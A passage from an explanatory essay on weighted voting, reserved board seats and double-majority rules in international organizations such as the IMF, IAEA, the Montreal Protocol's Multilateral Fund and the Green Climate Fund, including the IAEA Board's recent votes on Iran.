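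These figures are for the plenary body. On the Executive Board, each director casts a group's votes as a block, which adds another distortion. In 1999 Italy had 3.3% of the votes, but its director cast 4.27% on behalf of a group in which Italy held more than half of the votes. According to Petróczy's summary of later work, Leech and co-author R. Leech found that constituencies give too much influence to small European countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands. They also found that restoring basic votes to their 1946 level would help poorer countries but still leave the United States with outsized power.

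### Coin tosses and real governments

The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis have repeatedly criticized power indices since 1996. In response to a study of the European Union's Council, they objected that the indices ignore what governments want. An index treats a coalition of the United States, Iran and Cuba (if Cuba were a member) the same way as one of the United States, Canada and Britain.

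Leech replies that the indices are meant for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour, and that a designer should care about the rules themselves, whoever the members are and whatever they disagree about.

The opening example shows the limits of this reply. The state with 2 votes decides everything if the two states with 49 votes each always oppose each other, and nothing if they always agree, yet its index is one third in both cases. One third is a reasonable estimate for founders who cannot foresee the disputes of the next fifty years. But if they already know that two members will be rivals or allies, the index leaves out the most important thing they know.

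The assumption that governments vote by coin toss is also a large part of the reason the United States and Japan come out nearly equal in influence when a decision needs 85% of the votes. When governments vote at random, a coalition that reaches 85% usually only just does so, and would fall short without Japan's 6%. Real proposals that reach a vote at the IMF tend to have broad support. If every other member is in favour, the United States can still block a proposal but Japan can't.

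Petróczy describes two models by Aleskerov and colleagues that try to account for members' preferences. The first treats a coalition as more likely when its members are close geographically or belong to the same political and economic groupings, and the second uses trade between countries. When decisions require an 85% majority, the first model ranks the constituency led by the Netherlands as more powerful than the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the United States being the only member with a veto, and it suggests that the choice of preferences can affect the result as much as the voting rule does.

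### Deciding without a vote

The IMF's Executive Board rarely holds formal votes, and its chair looks instead for the "sense of the meeting". The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* (2017) shows how voting weights still affect that sense.

The written summary of a meeting uses set terms for the number of directors who held a view. "A few" means two to four, "some" means five or six, "many" means ten to fifteen, and "most" means fifteen or more. These terms don't reflect voting power. Eight directors can cast just over half the votes, so the other seventeen would qualify as "most" and still lose. For such cases the chair has other phrases that indicate voting strength, such as "a significant minority of the Board".

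Vote shares are public, so a director can do the same sum before speaking. The three directors for sub-Saharan Africa together cast 4.6% of the votes. To stop a loan, which needs a simple majority, they would need allies with about another 45%. With so little hope of winning, they do better to ask for a change in the terms than to oppose the loan. To block a decision that needs 85%, they need allies with only a little over 10%, so other members have much more reason to listen to them.

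Directors exert much of their influence before the board meets. *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board* (Luongo 2025) cites IMF employees who said that staff often consult directors on a loan beforehand and deal with their concerns, to make approval as likely as possible. The board almost always approves the loans that reach it.

A single dissenter can still force a vote under consensus, which is why Zamora calls consensus a kind of informal unanimity. But forcing a vote helps only a member that can win it or wants its opposition on the record.

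Lockwood Payton (2010) argues in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* that the states that ask for consensus are those that expect to lose under the formal voting rule. At the IMF these are developing countries. In bodies with equal votes they are the major powers, which is why rich countries came to favour consensus in the UN General Assembly after decolonization ended their majority.

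Lockwood Payton, who also co-wrote the count of voting rules in 266 organizations, tested the idea that consensus was a concession to members with few votes. She used 102 organizations whose charters let members decide by less than unanimity. At least one major power helped found 78% of the eighteen that also had a written consensus procedure, compared with 59% of the rest. This is weak support, because a gap that large would appear about one time in eight even if there were no real difference. Among the organizations that major powers helped found, 64% of those with a consensus procedure had weighted votes, compared with 43% of those without one, which also fits the idea. But the data record who founded each organization, not who asked for consensus. They also leave out bodies such as the General Assembly, where consensus developed without a written rule.

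Her account of the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea is better evidence. Developing countries made up well over two-thirds of the participants and wanted to decide by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the members of the European Economic Community wanted consensus. The majority could have imposed its rule, but the powerful minority refused to negotiate on those terms, and a treaty on the oceans was worth little without their main users. Under a 1974 "Gentleman's Agreement", the conference would vote on substantive matters only after exhausting all efforts at consensus, and declaring those efforts exhausted required a two-thirds majority.

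### What a seat is worth

If directors settle most matters by talking, a seat on the board should be valuable even to a country with few votes. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker, 2010) compares developing countries on the World Bank's board with those off it. Countries on the board could expect more than twice as much funding from the IBRD, the Bank's original lending arm. The difference averaged $60 million, and it grew in years when IBRD loans were in high demand, particularly for countries in the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker think informal rules and norms in the boardroom explain this better than votes do.

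They found no significant effect at IDA, which lends to the poorest countries. IDA allocates most of its money by a formula that relies on staff ratings of each country's policies, so a director has less to influence. Before 1989, when the ratings counted for less, countries on the board did receive more from IDA than others.

Countries on a board are hard to compare with countries off it because seats aren't assigned at random. A government that is good at winning a seat may also be good at winning loans, and one that expects a crisis may try harder for a seat. Luongo avoids much of this problem by studying two groups of African countries at the IMF, one mostly English-speaking and the other mostly French-speaking. The members of each group take turns holding its director's seat, in an order fixed long beforehand. For 1980 to 2019, he compared the conditions on a country's IMF loans in years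 when one of its nationals was director or alternate director with the conditions in other years.

Countries with a national on the board had about four more conditions a year, an increase of 0.4 standard deviations. The effect was nearly the same for a director (4.4) as for an alternate (4.2). A director of any nationality casts the whole group's votes, and an alternate votes only when standing in for the director, so the votes are unlikely to be the cause.

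Directors seem to work for their own countries. They took part in 10 of the 19 loan negotiations in which the borrower had a national on the board, but in only 34 of the 196 others. African directors also spoke for nearly twice as long when the board was discussing their home country. A seat also comes with advisers, who study the board's papers, draft positions and keep governments informed, according to Mountford (2008), *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund*.

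The extra conditions are less clearly a benefit. Borrowers usually complain about conditions, though a government may welcome one that forces through a reform it already wants and lets it blame the IMF. Luongo argues that small states go along with the major powers on most business and in return get to shape their own loans. He finds statistically significant increases in labour conditions and in conditions on poverty, the environment and institutions. He thinks the labour conditions weaken unions that might organize protests, and the others make a loan more popular. He finds no statistically significant increase in the conditions the United States favours, which cover debt, privatization, trade and investment. But the estimate for these is about as large as the one for labour conditions, only less precise, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The sample is also limited to Africa, and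 the order of rotation does not fully explain who gets a seat, as fast-growing countries with weak state capacity were somewhat more likely to have one.

This method cannot measure the influence of the United States, because it has always had a director. Researchers look instead at who gets favourable treatment, such as the better terms that American allies seem to get from the IMF. At the World Bank, Malik and Stone (2018), in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*, used the Bank's own reports to study when it releases money that a project's performance does not justify. This happened more often when Fortune 500 companies were contractors on the project or had investments at stake, and the Bank's evaluations of such projects were also inflated. The pattern appeared only for companies based in the United States or Japan, the Bank's two largest shareholders. This is only a correlation,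 and the influence seems to run through corporate lobbying, which vote shares do not measure.

Votes and informal influence can also work together. Luongo recounts press reports that about half of the IMF's directors had concerns about a recent large loan to Argentina, suspecting that the Trump administration's liking for President Javier Milei's government had mattered more than economic policy. The board still approved the loan. Because votes are weighted, half the directors can easily hold less than half the votes.

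## Board seats reserved for the most advanced states at the IAEA

The IAEA gives states with advanced nuclear technology lasting seats on its executive board, but no extra votes. The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and runs safeguards, a system of inspections and record-keeping meant to show that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Thirteen of the 35 members of its Board of Governors hold designated seats, which the outgoing Board fills each year. The General Conference, which includes all member states, elects the other 22.

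Every Board member has one vote and none has a veto. The United States has by far the most votes at the IMF, but on this Board its vote counts the same as that of any small state elected by the Conference. Its advantage is that it can keep its seat indefinitely, while most elected members have to leave after two years.

### How the Board fills its seats

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials, chiefly uranium and thorium. The Board then adds the most advanced member from each of eight areas that has none of the ten. In practice the ten cover five areas, so the Board adds three members, for a total of thirteen. The Statute does not fix this total, so the Board would add no members if the ten covered all eight areas, and six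 if they covered only two.

The table lists the states that held the designated seats in 2023–24. These are the Board members listed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors*, excluding the states that the Conference elected in 2022 and 2023.

| Area | Designated members, 2023–24 | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
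| Latin America | Argentina | 5 |
| Western Europe | Finland, France, Germany, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
| Seats that move between areas | None | 2 |

A designation lasts one year, but the Board can renew it without limit. Elected members serve two years, and those in the twenty seats tied to a single area cannot stand for the following term. The IAEA had 180 members in 2025, so 167 states without a designated seat compete for the eleven elected seats that open each year. On average, each would win a seat about once every fifteen years. States that belong to no area group cannot stand.

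Designated members seldom change. Ten states joined the first Board in 1957 as the most advanced in the world or in their area. Nine of them held designated seats in 2023–24, counting Russia as the successor to the Soviet Union. The tenth, Brazil, held an elected seat. Argentina and Brazil alternate in the Latin American designated seat, and the Conference usually elects the other to the Board.

The designations do not follow technical rank closely. In 2023, designated seats went to Finland, which has five power reactors, and Australia, which mines uranium but has no power reactors. South Korea, with more than twenty, had to win an election. Australia benefits from being in an area with few nuclear programmes, while South Korea is in the Far East with China and Japan. Finland had just finished a term as an elected member, which suggests that Western European states rotate their fourth designated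 seat.

The Board has also passed over a region's most advanced state for political reasons. In 1977 it designated Egypt for Africa in place of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear programme but was under apartheid. South Africa regained the seat after apartheid ended.

### The negotiations of 1955 to 1957

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the negotiations over the IAEA's Statute from the agency's archives. In 1955 the United States circulated a draft with a board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, and five to other principal producers and contributors of nuclear material. The General Conference would elect only the remaining six members. Israel commented that no other major international organization chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

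Twelve states met in Washington from February to June 1956 to revise the draft. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, uranium producers such as Belgium and South Africa, and two large developing countries, India and Brazil. Most agreed that the biggest contributors should have seats without an election, but the five seats for other producers were more controversial. Burma feared a "monopoly", and Denmark foresaw "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status".

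Belgium, whose colony in the Congo was a major source of uranium, argued that the agency could not exist without the producers' material, and that they should therefore have seats "as a right accruing to them as producers". India, taking the position of countries that would depend on the technology, warned that if a few industrially advanced countries dominated the Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Creditors and borrowers have much the same dispute at the IMF.

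India was the first to propose eight geographical areas, and the final list closely followed its proposal. It did not insist that every seat be filled by election, and the area rule then gave it a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia.

The twelve settled on 23 seats:

- The five most advanced members got seats, as did the most advanced member in each area that had none of the five. This produced ten designated members on the first Board.
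- Two seats went to other producers of source materials, chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one to a supplier of technical assistance. The holders of these three seats had to change every year.
- The General Conference elected ten members.

Designated members held 13 of 23 seats, or 57%, compared with 63% in the American draft. They could still pass an ordinary decision without any votes from elected members, so the compromise did little to answer India's objection about numbers. But it spread the designated seats more widely, since Brazil, India, South Africa, Australia and Japan all got one through the area rule.

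The compromise also changed the criterion for the main designated seats from how much assistance and material a state contributed, as in the American draft, to how advanced the state is. An advanced state can therefore keep its seat without sharing anything, whereas an IMF member has to pay in its quota to get most of its votes.

When 86 states met in New York that autumn to adopt the Statute, the twelve and their allies resisted any change to what they called a "delicate balance". The Philippines proposed electing the three members meant to represent producers and suppliers of assistance, but did not push for a vote because it did not want to delay the agency. The Statute came into force on 29 July 1957. Since no outgoing Board existed yet, a Preparatory Commission made the first designations. Later amendments abolished those three seats and added mostly elected ones, which cut the share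 of designated seats to 37%.

### No agreed meaning of "most advanced"

During the 1956 talks, Egypt argued that countries claiming a seat for their superiority in atomic energy should have to prove that superiority. The Statute does not require such proof, define "most advanced", or list any data for the Board to consult. The official list of designated members in 1957 distinguished the five most advanced in the world from those that were only the leaders of their areas. Later lists dropped the distinction, so outsiders could no longer see even a rough ranking.

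Belgium proposed a more concrete test in 1969, based partly on a country's nuclear generating capacity and its work on the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. Spain went further in 1982, proposing that designated seats go to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, as verified by the IAEA. The number of seats would also have grown with the agency's membership. Spain expected 20 states to qualify for designation in 1983 and 23 by 1987.

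Generating capacity is easy to measure, but it is a crude guide to how advanced a country's nuclear technology is. It doesn't distinguish countries that design reactors from those that buy them abroad, and it ignores uranium mining. Kazakhstan is the world's largest producer of uranium but is only now building its first nuclear power plant, according to Edwards (2026), in *Regional Groupings and the Distribution of Political Power in International Organizations*. Spain's test would rank it with countries that have no nuclear industry.

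Spain's proposal failed for political reasons as well. Developing countries wanted more elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and largely ignored the proposal. The Soviet Union saw no need for such a radical change.

In 1988, a working group compared six ways to divide the seats: by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source materials and financial contributions. It concluded that looking for a single decisive factor was futile.

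In June 1995 the Board set up an expert group to develop criteria for designation. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), a report to the General Conference, reproduces the group's list.

| Criterion | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors, total capacity, capacity per person, ability to design and build them |
| Source materials and fuel cycle | Uranium production, enrichment and reprocessing capacity, waste storage |
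| Radiation protection and safety | Independent regulator, monitoring, trained staff |
| Research and development | Budget, published papers, patents, researchers with doctorates |
| Nuclear applications | Production of radioisotopes, uses in medicine, farming and industry |
| International collaboration | Experts lent to the IAEA, trainees received, financial contributions |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation | Membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), commitment to disarmament |

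The group sorted the indicators into those that could be counted, those that could be graded or answered yes or no, and those that were difficult to evaluate, such as a commitment to disarmament. Members disagreed about whether to include financial contributions and the whole non-proliferation criterion. That criterion would have counted against India, which has a designated seat but has never joined the NPT.

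There was "a fair measure of support" for the list but none for any set of weights. The weights could decide which state won a seat. Suppose state A scores 9 out of 10 on reactors and 2 on the fuel cycle, while state B scores 4 and 8. If reactors count for 70% of the total, A leads by 6.9 to 5.2. If they count for 40%, B leads by 6.4 to 4.8. Governments already knew their own strengths, so anyone proposing weights was also proposing who should have a seat.

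The Board's chairman thought agreement on weights might not be possible and proposed using the list as a guideline without weights. He tied this to a plan to enlarge the Board, and the combined proposal failed. Mayhew finds that nobody has attempted a comparable exercise since.

The lack of a definition of "most advanced" has probably helped the Board renew its designations each year without much argument. It also means that a state that isn't designated has no figure to dispute. The IMF at least publishes a formula, so members can see how far their quotas depart from it.

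### What the Board decides

The Board approves safeguards agreements, supervises inspections, recommends the budget and considers applications for membership. It also appoints the Director General, who runs the agency under the Board's authority. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but decisions on the size of the budget need two-thirds.

The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's members, admits and suspends states, approves the appointment of the Director General and votes on amendments to the Statute. It can approve the Board's proposed budget or send it back with recommendations, but cannot write its own. It can discuss anything within the scope of the Statute, though on matters that belong to the Board it can usually only make recommendations. The Board does not need the Conference's approval to report that a state has broken its safeguards obligations.

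A permanent seat on the Board is valuable because the Board has so much power. Iran has complained since 2015 of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of advanced states. The description is fair, since designated members help choose the next designated members. The Philippines had made a more fundamental objection in 1988, that an organization open to all states could not justify different classes of Board member. Britain responded to the later criticism by insisting that the Board was the agency's highest policy-making body.

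No state has a veto, but a group of states can block a budget, which needs a two-thirds majority. If all 35 Board members vote, that majority is 24 votes, so 12 members can block it. In 1985 Belgium supported a Spanish plan for a Board of 44, partly because the plan kept this "blocking third". Belgium added that, however regrettable it might seem, no reform without this feature had any chance.

Belgium probably meant a third of the seats for the Western industrial countries. North America and Western Europe have ten seats between them, and with Australia and Japan they have twelve, exactly the number needed to block a budget. Under Spain's plan the same countries would have had 15 of 44 seats, again exactly enough. The thirteen designated members could also block a budget, but they include Russia, China and India, so they are less likely to act together.

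Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so a third of the Board cannot block them. The Board can extend the two-thirds rule to other questions, but that decision also takes only a simple majority. The Western countries can therefore block the agency's spending on their own, but they need allies to pass or stop anything else. If every member votes on an ordinary question, a side needs 18 votes, so even a united group of designated members would need the support of five elected ones.

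### Russia and China outvoted on Iran

The NPT requires Iran to accept safeguards on its nuclear material. By 2025 the IAEA had spent years investigating traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. The Board has since passed four resolutions on Iran over the opposition of Russia and China, both of which have nuclear weapons and designated seats.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Third state against | What the Board did |
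|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso | Found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Niger | Demanded information on enriched uranium and bombed sites |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Niger | Demanded full information and access again |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Niger | Reported Iran to the UN Security Council |

All four resolutions would have passed even under a two-thirds rule, because abstentions do not count as votes. In June 2026 one member could not vote because it had not paid its contributions, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). At the IAEA, a state's payments affect whether it can vote, but not how many votes it has.

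Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the first vote, and the United States soon joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not the bombed ones. After the November vote, Iran ended an agreement on resuming inspections that it had made with the agency in Cairo two months earlier.

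The agency still could not account for 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* explains that, by an IAEA measure, this is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further.

In September 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the decision had no legal basis and politicized a technical matter. The Council is unlikely to act because both can veto any action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In February 2006, Russia and China had voted with the Board's majority to report Iran. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Board's voting rule was the same both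 times, but in 2006 the states with a veto in the Council agreed with the Board's decision.

At a Security Council meeting in October, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran replied in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, as the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports.

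At the Board's meeting that month, Russia presented a joint declaration with China and Iran calling dialogue the only way forward, according to *Russia, China, Iran Call Dialogue Only Way to Resolve Situation* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to admit inspectors, but Iran still had not let them into the bombed sites.

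These votes are good evidence that a designated seat gives no veto. They are weaker evidence that the Board can overrule capable states, because capable states were on both sides. The United States, Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, and together with Germany they proposed the resolutions of June and September 2026. A vote that the United States lost would be a harder test. Russia and China had less reason to seek a veto on the Board because they already had one in the Security Council.

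### Reserved seats at the ILO, ICAO and the IMO

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has an older version of the designated seat. Governments hold 28 of the 56 seats on its Governing Body, and employers and workers share the rest. Ten of the government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance", among them the United States, China, India and Germany. The Governing Body decides which states qualify, but an impartial committee must consider the question first, and a state that is not chosen can appeal to the plenary body. India complained when the ILO left it off the original list in 1919, and it won a place in 1922. The IAEA Statute provides for no such committee or appeal.

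The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) divide their councils into categories. ICAO's Council has 11 seats for states of chief importance in air transport, 12 for those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and 13 to ensure that every region is represented. The IMO's Council has ten seats for the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, ten for those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and 20 for other states with a special interest in shipping, chosen partly for geographic balance. In both organizations, the assembly of all member states elects the council members in every category, so a large airline industry or merchant fleet makes a state a strong candidate but does not guarantee it a seat.

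After invading Ukraine, Russia failed to win enough votes to stay on ICAO's Council in 2022 and the IMO's in 2023. It kept its designated seat on the IAEA's Board, even though its forces were occupying Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, because the outgoing Board fills the designated seats without a vote of the General Conference.

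## Decisions that need two majorities

Weighted votes and reserved seats do little to protect the side with fewer votes. Creditors can outvote borrowers on any loan at the IMF, and the IAEA's Board decides most questions by simple majority. Under a double majority, a decision must pass two separate counts, so a group that controls one of them can block it even if it is far behind in the other.

The best-known example is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on cutting the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developed countries pay into the Fund, and developing countries get grants to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The Fund's executive board, the Executive Committee, sets the rules for grants and approves the larger projects.

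### Ten votes out of fourteen

Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the Committee, and each group picks its own members. Under the UN Environment Programme's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*, members must first exhaust all efforts at consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries. When all fourteen vote, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group.

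| Developing countries in favour | Developed countries in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, no majority of developed countries |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, short of two-thirds |

Any four members of one group can therefore block a decision, and so can any five members from the two groups combined. Abstaining does not count as opposition. If all seven developing countries support a project and four donors abstain, two of the remaining three donors are enough to pass it.

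Fourteen members can split into supporters and opponents in 16,384 ways, and a proposal gets ten votes or more in 1,471 of them. The group majorities defeat the proposal in only 70 of those 1,471, when every member of one group supports it but only three members of the other do. But countries in a group often vote together, so these cases are more likely in practice than 70 in 1,471.

The group majorities matter much more in the plenary body, the Meeting of the Parties, which sets the Fund's budget under the same rule. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the parties to the treaty, so if a two-thirds majority alone were enough, they could decide without any donor's support how much the donors should pay.

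Within each group, all votes are equal. Donors pay according to the UN's scale of assessments, which charges the United States the most, but in 2025 the American vote on the Committee counted the same as Lithuania's. To block a decision, the United States needs the support of three other developed countries or of any four members. The rules don't reserve a seat for the United States, but its group chose it for the first Committee in 1990 and for the 2025 Committee, according to the Multilateral Fund's list. The group chose it again for the current Committee, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/19*.

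### From chemical use to groups of countries

The original treaty also required two majorities, but it based the second on consumption of the controlled chemicals. Under the 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (*Official Journal of the European Communities*, 1988), parties could tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The new limits bound every party, including those that had voted against them.

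Loosening the treaty was harder than tightening it. A 50% cut in CFCs would take effect in 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The biggest users could block tighter limits, but such limits would have achieved little without their participation.

This test measured current use, but the danger to the ozone layer depended heavily on future use. By June 1990 the treaty's 60 parties were responsible for over 90% of production and consumption, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the meeting in London that two of the newly industrializing countries still outside the treaty represented over a third of mankind. He clearly meant India and China.

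The treaty let developing countries delay the cuts for ten years, as long as they used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year. India and China had no limit outside the treaty, and even under its limit their population of about two billion could have used almost 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the world's consumption in the mid-1980s.

Both countries wanted money and technology before they would join. The United States at first opposed any fund, apparently because it feared setting a precedent for more expensive environmental problems, as Gallagher wrote in the *Houston Journal of International Law* in 1991. Once the United States gave way, governments argued about who would control the money. Donors favoured the World Bank, where they had most of the votes, while several developing countries wanted the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) alone to run the Fund. Under the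 compromise, UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the World Bank carried out the work, overseen by a committee that neither side could control.

The London meeting replaced the consumption test with the two group majorities, and UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* applies them to limits on the chemicals and to the Fund. Gallagher sees the change as a sign of greater concern for developing countries that used little of the chemicals.

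The old test also had a practical problem. At the same meeting, countries agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, while developing countries kept their ten-year delay. As developed countries gave up the chemicals, developing countries would have accounted for more of the remaining consumption and gained the power to block tighter limits. Developed countries would therefore have lost influence by complying with the treaty. Requiring a majority in each group avoids this problem, whether or not the negotiators noticed it, because it does not depend on how much each country uses.

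After the parties adopted the changes, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend that her government sign it, and China's delegate promised to recommend ratification. The Fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if countries such as India and China joined. China joined in June 1991, and the parties raised the total to $200 million that month, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined in 1992.

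It is hard to know how much the voting rule contributed, because India and China were responding to a package that also included grants, access to technology and the ten-year delay. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the Fund and the rules on sharing technology. Parties also had to stop trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave outsiders another reason to join. But the grants alone were a modest offer. One study put India's extra costs at $1 billion between 1990 and 2010, so India needed some assurance about later payments. Developing countries held half the seats on the Committee, which gave them a say in how the Fund would spend its money.

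### Consensus on the Committee

The Committee seems never to have used its voting rule. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit 2004), a paper for Germany's development ministry, says the Committee was still deciding everything by consensus in 2004. An undated slide presentation, *The Multilateral Fund Governance, Business Model, Access*, also says that members have always decided by consensus.

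With no votes to study, we can only infer what the rule does. Jakobeit reports that once the Committee was working, both sides found that the fears they had voiced earlier hardly mattered. He also draws on the political scientist Ngaire Woods, who argued that people around a table keep an informal tally of how a vote would go. When a decision needs two majorities, they keep two tallies, and a chair cannot declare a consensus that one side would reject. At the IMF, by contrast, directors with just over half the votes can support a consensus that most borrowers dislike.

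Developing countries defended this equality in 1992, when some governments wanted to close the Fund. India Environment Portal's report *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* quotes a Malaysian delegate who called the Fund "a unique experiment, with equal voting rights for North and South". He contrasted it with the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a newer fund that he thought lacked developing countries' confidence. The parties made the Fund permanent but agreed to review it in 1995.

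Equality between two groups doesn't protect every country inside them. At the London meeting, the delegate of Trinidad and Tobago asked for explicit representation of small islands and low-lying countries, which were especially exposed to environmental change. These countries belonged to the same group as Brazil and Mexico, whose interests could be quite different, and the rule requires the support of only a majority of the group.

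### Other ways to count twice

Other organizations have tried variations on the rule. The table compares the votes they need for a contested decision when every member votes.

| Body | Needed to pass | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, 14 members | Two-thirds, with a majority of each group | Four from one group, or any five |
| GEF Council, 32 members representing all participating countries | 60% of countries and 60% of contributions | Countries that make up over 40% of either total |
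| International Seabed Authority's Council, 36 members | Two-thirds, with no chamber's majority against | Three of the four members of a small chamber, a majority of the developing countries' chamber, or any 13 |
| Green Climate Fund's Board, 24 members | 80% | Any five |

The GEF pays for projects in developing countries that have global environmental benefits, such as protecting biodiversity. The World Bank dominated it during its trial phase from 1991 to 1994. The countries that signed the UN treaties on climate change and biodiversity in 1992 agreed to use it, but would make the relationship permanent only if the GEF was reformed.

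The reformed GEF requires a majority by country and a majority by contribution, instead of majorities in two fixed groups. If 180 countries participated, a decision would need 108 of them, so 73 could block it. Donors that together have provided more than 40% of the contributions can also block a decision. A large donor therefore has more influence than a small one, unlike on the Multilateral Fund's Committee.

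Jakobeit found that the Council took no formal votes in its first ten years. This may be partly because a vote required someone to circulate a written motion at an earlier meeting. He also identifies limits on what the second count achieved. The Council met only twice a year, and some members from developing countries lacked the expert staff to challenge a proposal. Developing countries could block spending they disliked, but they couldn't make the GEF spend more, because donors decided how much to give.

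The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. Under a 1994 agreement that revised the mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its Council has four chambers. Three have four members each: major consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the same minerals from land. The fourth contains the developing countries that hold the Council's other seats. The agreement sets aside a place among the consumers for the United States, which has never joined the Authority.

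Each of these chambers makes up a much smaller share of the whole body than each group does on the Multilateral Fund's Committee. Three importers can block a decision that the other 33 members support. The founders gave this power to both importers and exporters because their interests conflict. Countries that import nickel or copper want cheap supplies from the seabed, while countries that mine these metals on land don't want the competition.

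The effect of a double majority depends on what happens if members don't agree. When the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless the Council rejects it, usually within 60 days. Rejection needs two-thirds of the Council and a majority in every chamber, so two investors out of four can save a plan that everyone else opposes. The same chambers that make it hard to pass other decisions therefore make it hard to stop mining. The 1987 ozone treaty likewise made its 50% cut automatic unless two large majorities voted to cancel it.

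The Green Climate Fund shows the problems of having no voting rule for when consensus fails. It helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, and developing and developed countries each hold half of the 24 Board seats. At first the Board could decide only by consensus, so every member had a veto. *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reports that the United States vetoed a Chinese project in October 2018, and that the Board had repeatedly considered several policy questions without reaching a decision.

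Developing countries disagreed about the solution. Representatives of the most vulnerable ones joined rich countries in asking for a voting rule, because they wanted money to flow faster, while emerging economies resisted. The Board agreed on a voting rule later in 2019, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. The Fiji Times' copy of the story, published under the same title, adds that members raised the threshold from a proposed two-thirds to 80%.

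With 24 members voting, an 80% threshold requires 20 votes. Neither half of the Board can pass anything without at least eight votes from the other, so the threshold has much the same effect as requiring a majority in each group. At two-thirds, or 16 votes, one half would have needed only four votes from the other.

Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran resisted voting the longest because they worried it could hurt developing countries. Developing countries were a more diverse group than the donors, so one of them could not count on finding four others to help it block a decision. Having its own veto was safer, but any other member's veto could also stop its projects, as China had found.

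### Voting by count and by account

O'Neill and Peleg recommend a simpler double majority for ordinary decisions. Each member votes once, and the organization tallies the votes in two ways. The "count" is the number of members in favour, and the "account" is their total weight, which could be based on financial contributions or population. A proposal passes if it has more than half of each.

The idea comes from a seventeenth-century dispute in Kremsier, a town in Moravia. Forty of the 45 members of its Jewish community voted for one candidate as *shamash*, the synagogue's caretaker. The other five were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60% of the community's dues. An old local rule required a majority of both people and money. The candidate's supporters asked Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal to set the rule aside.

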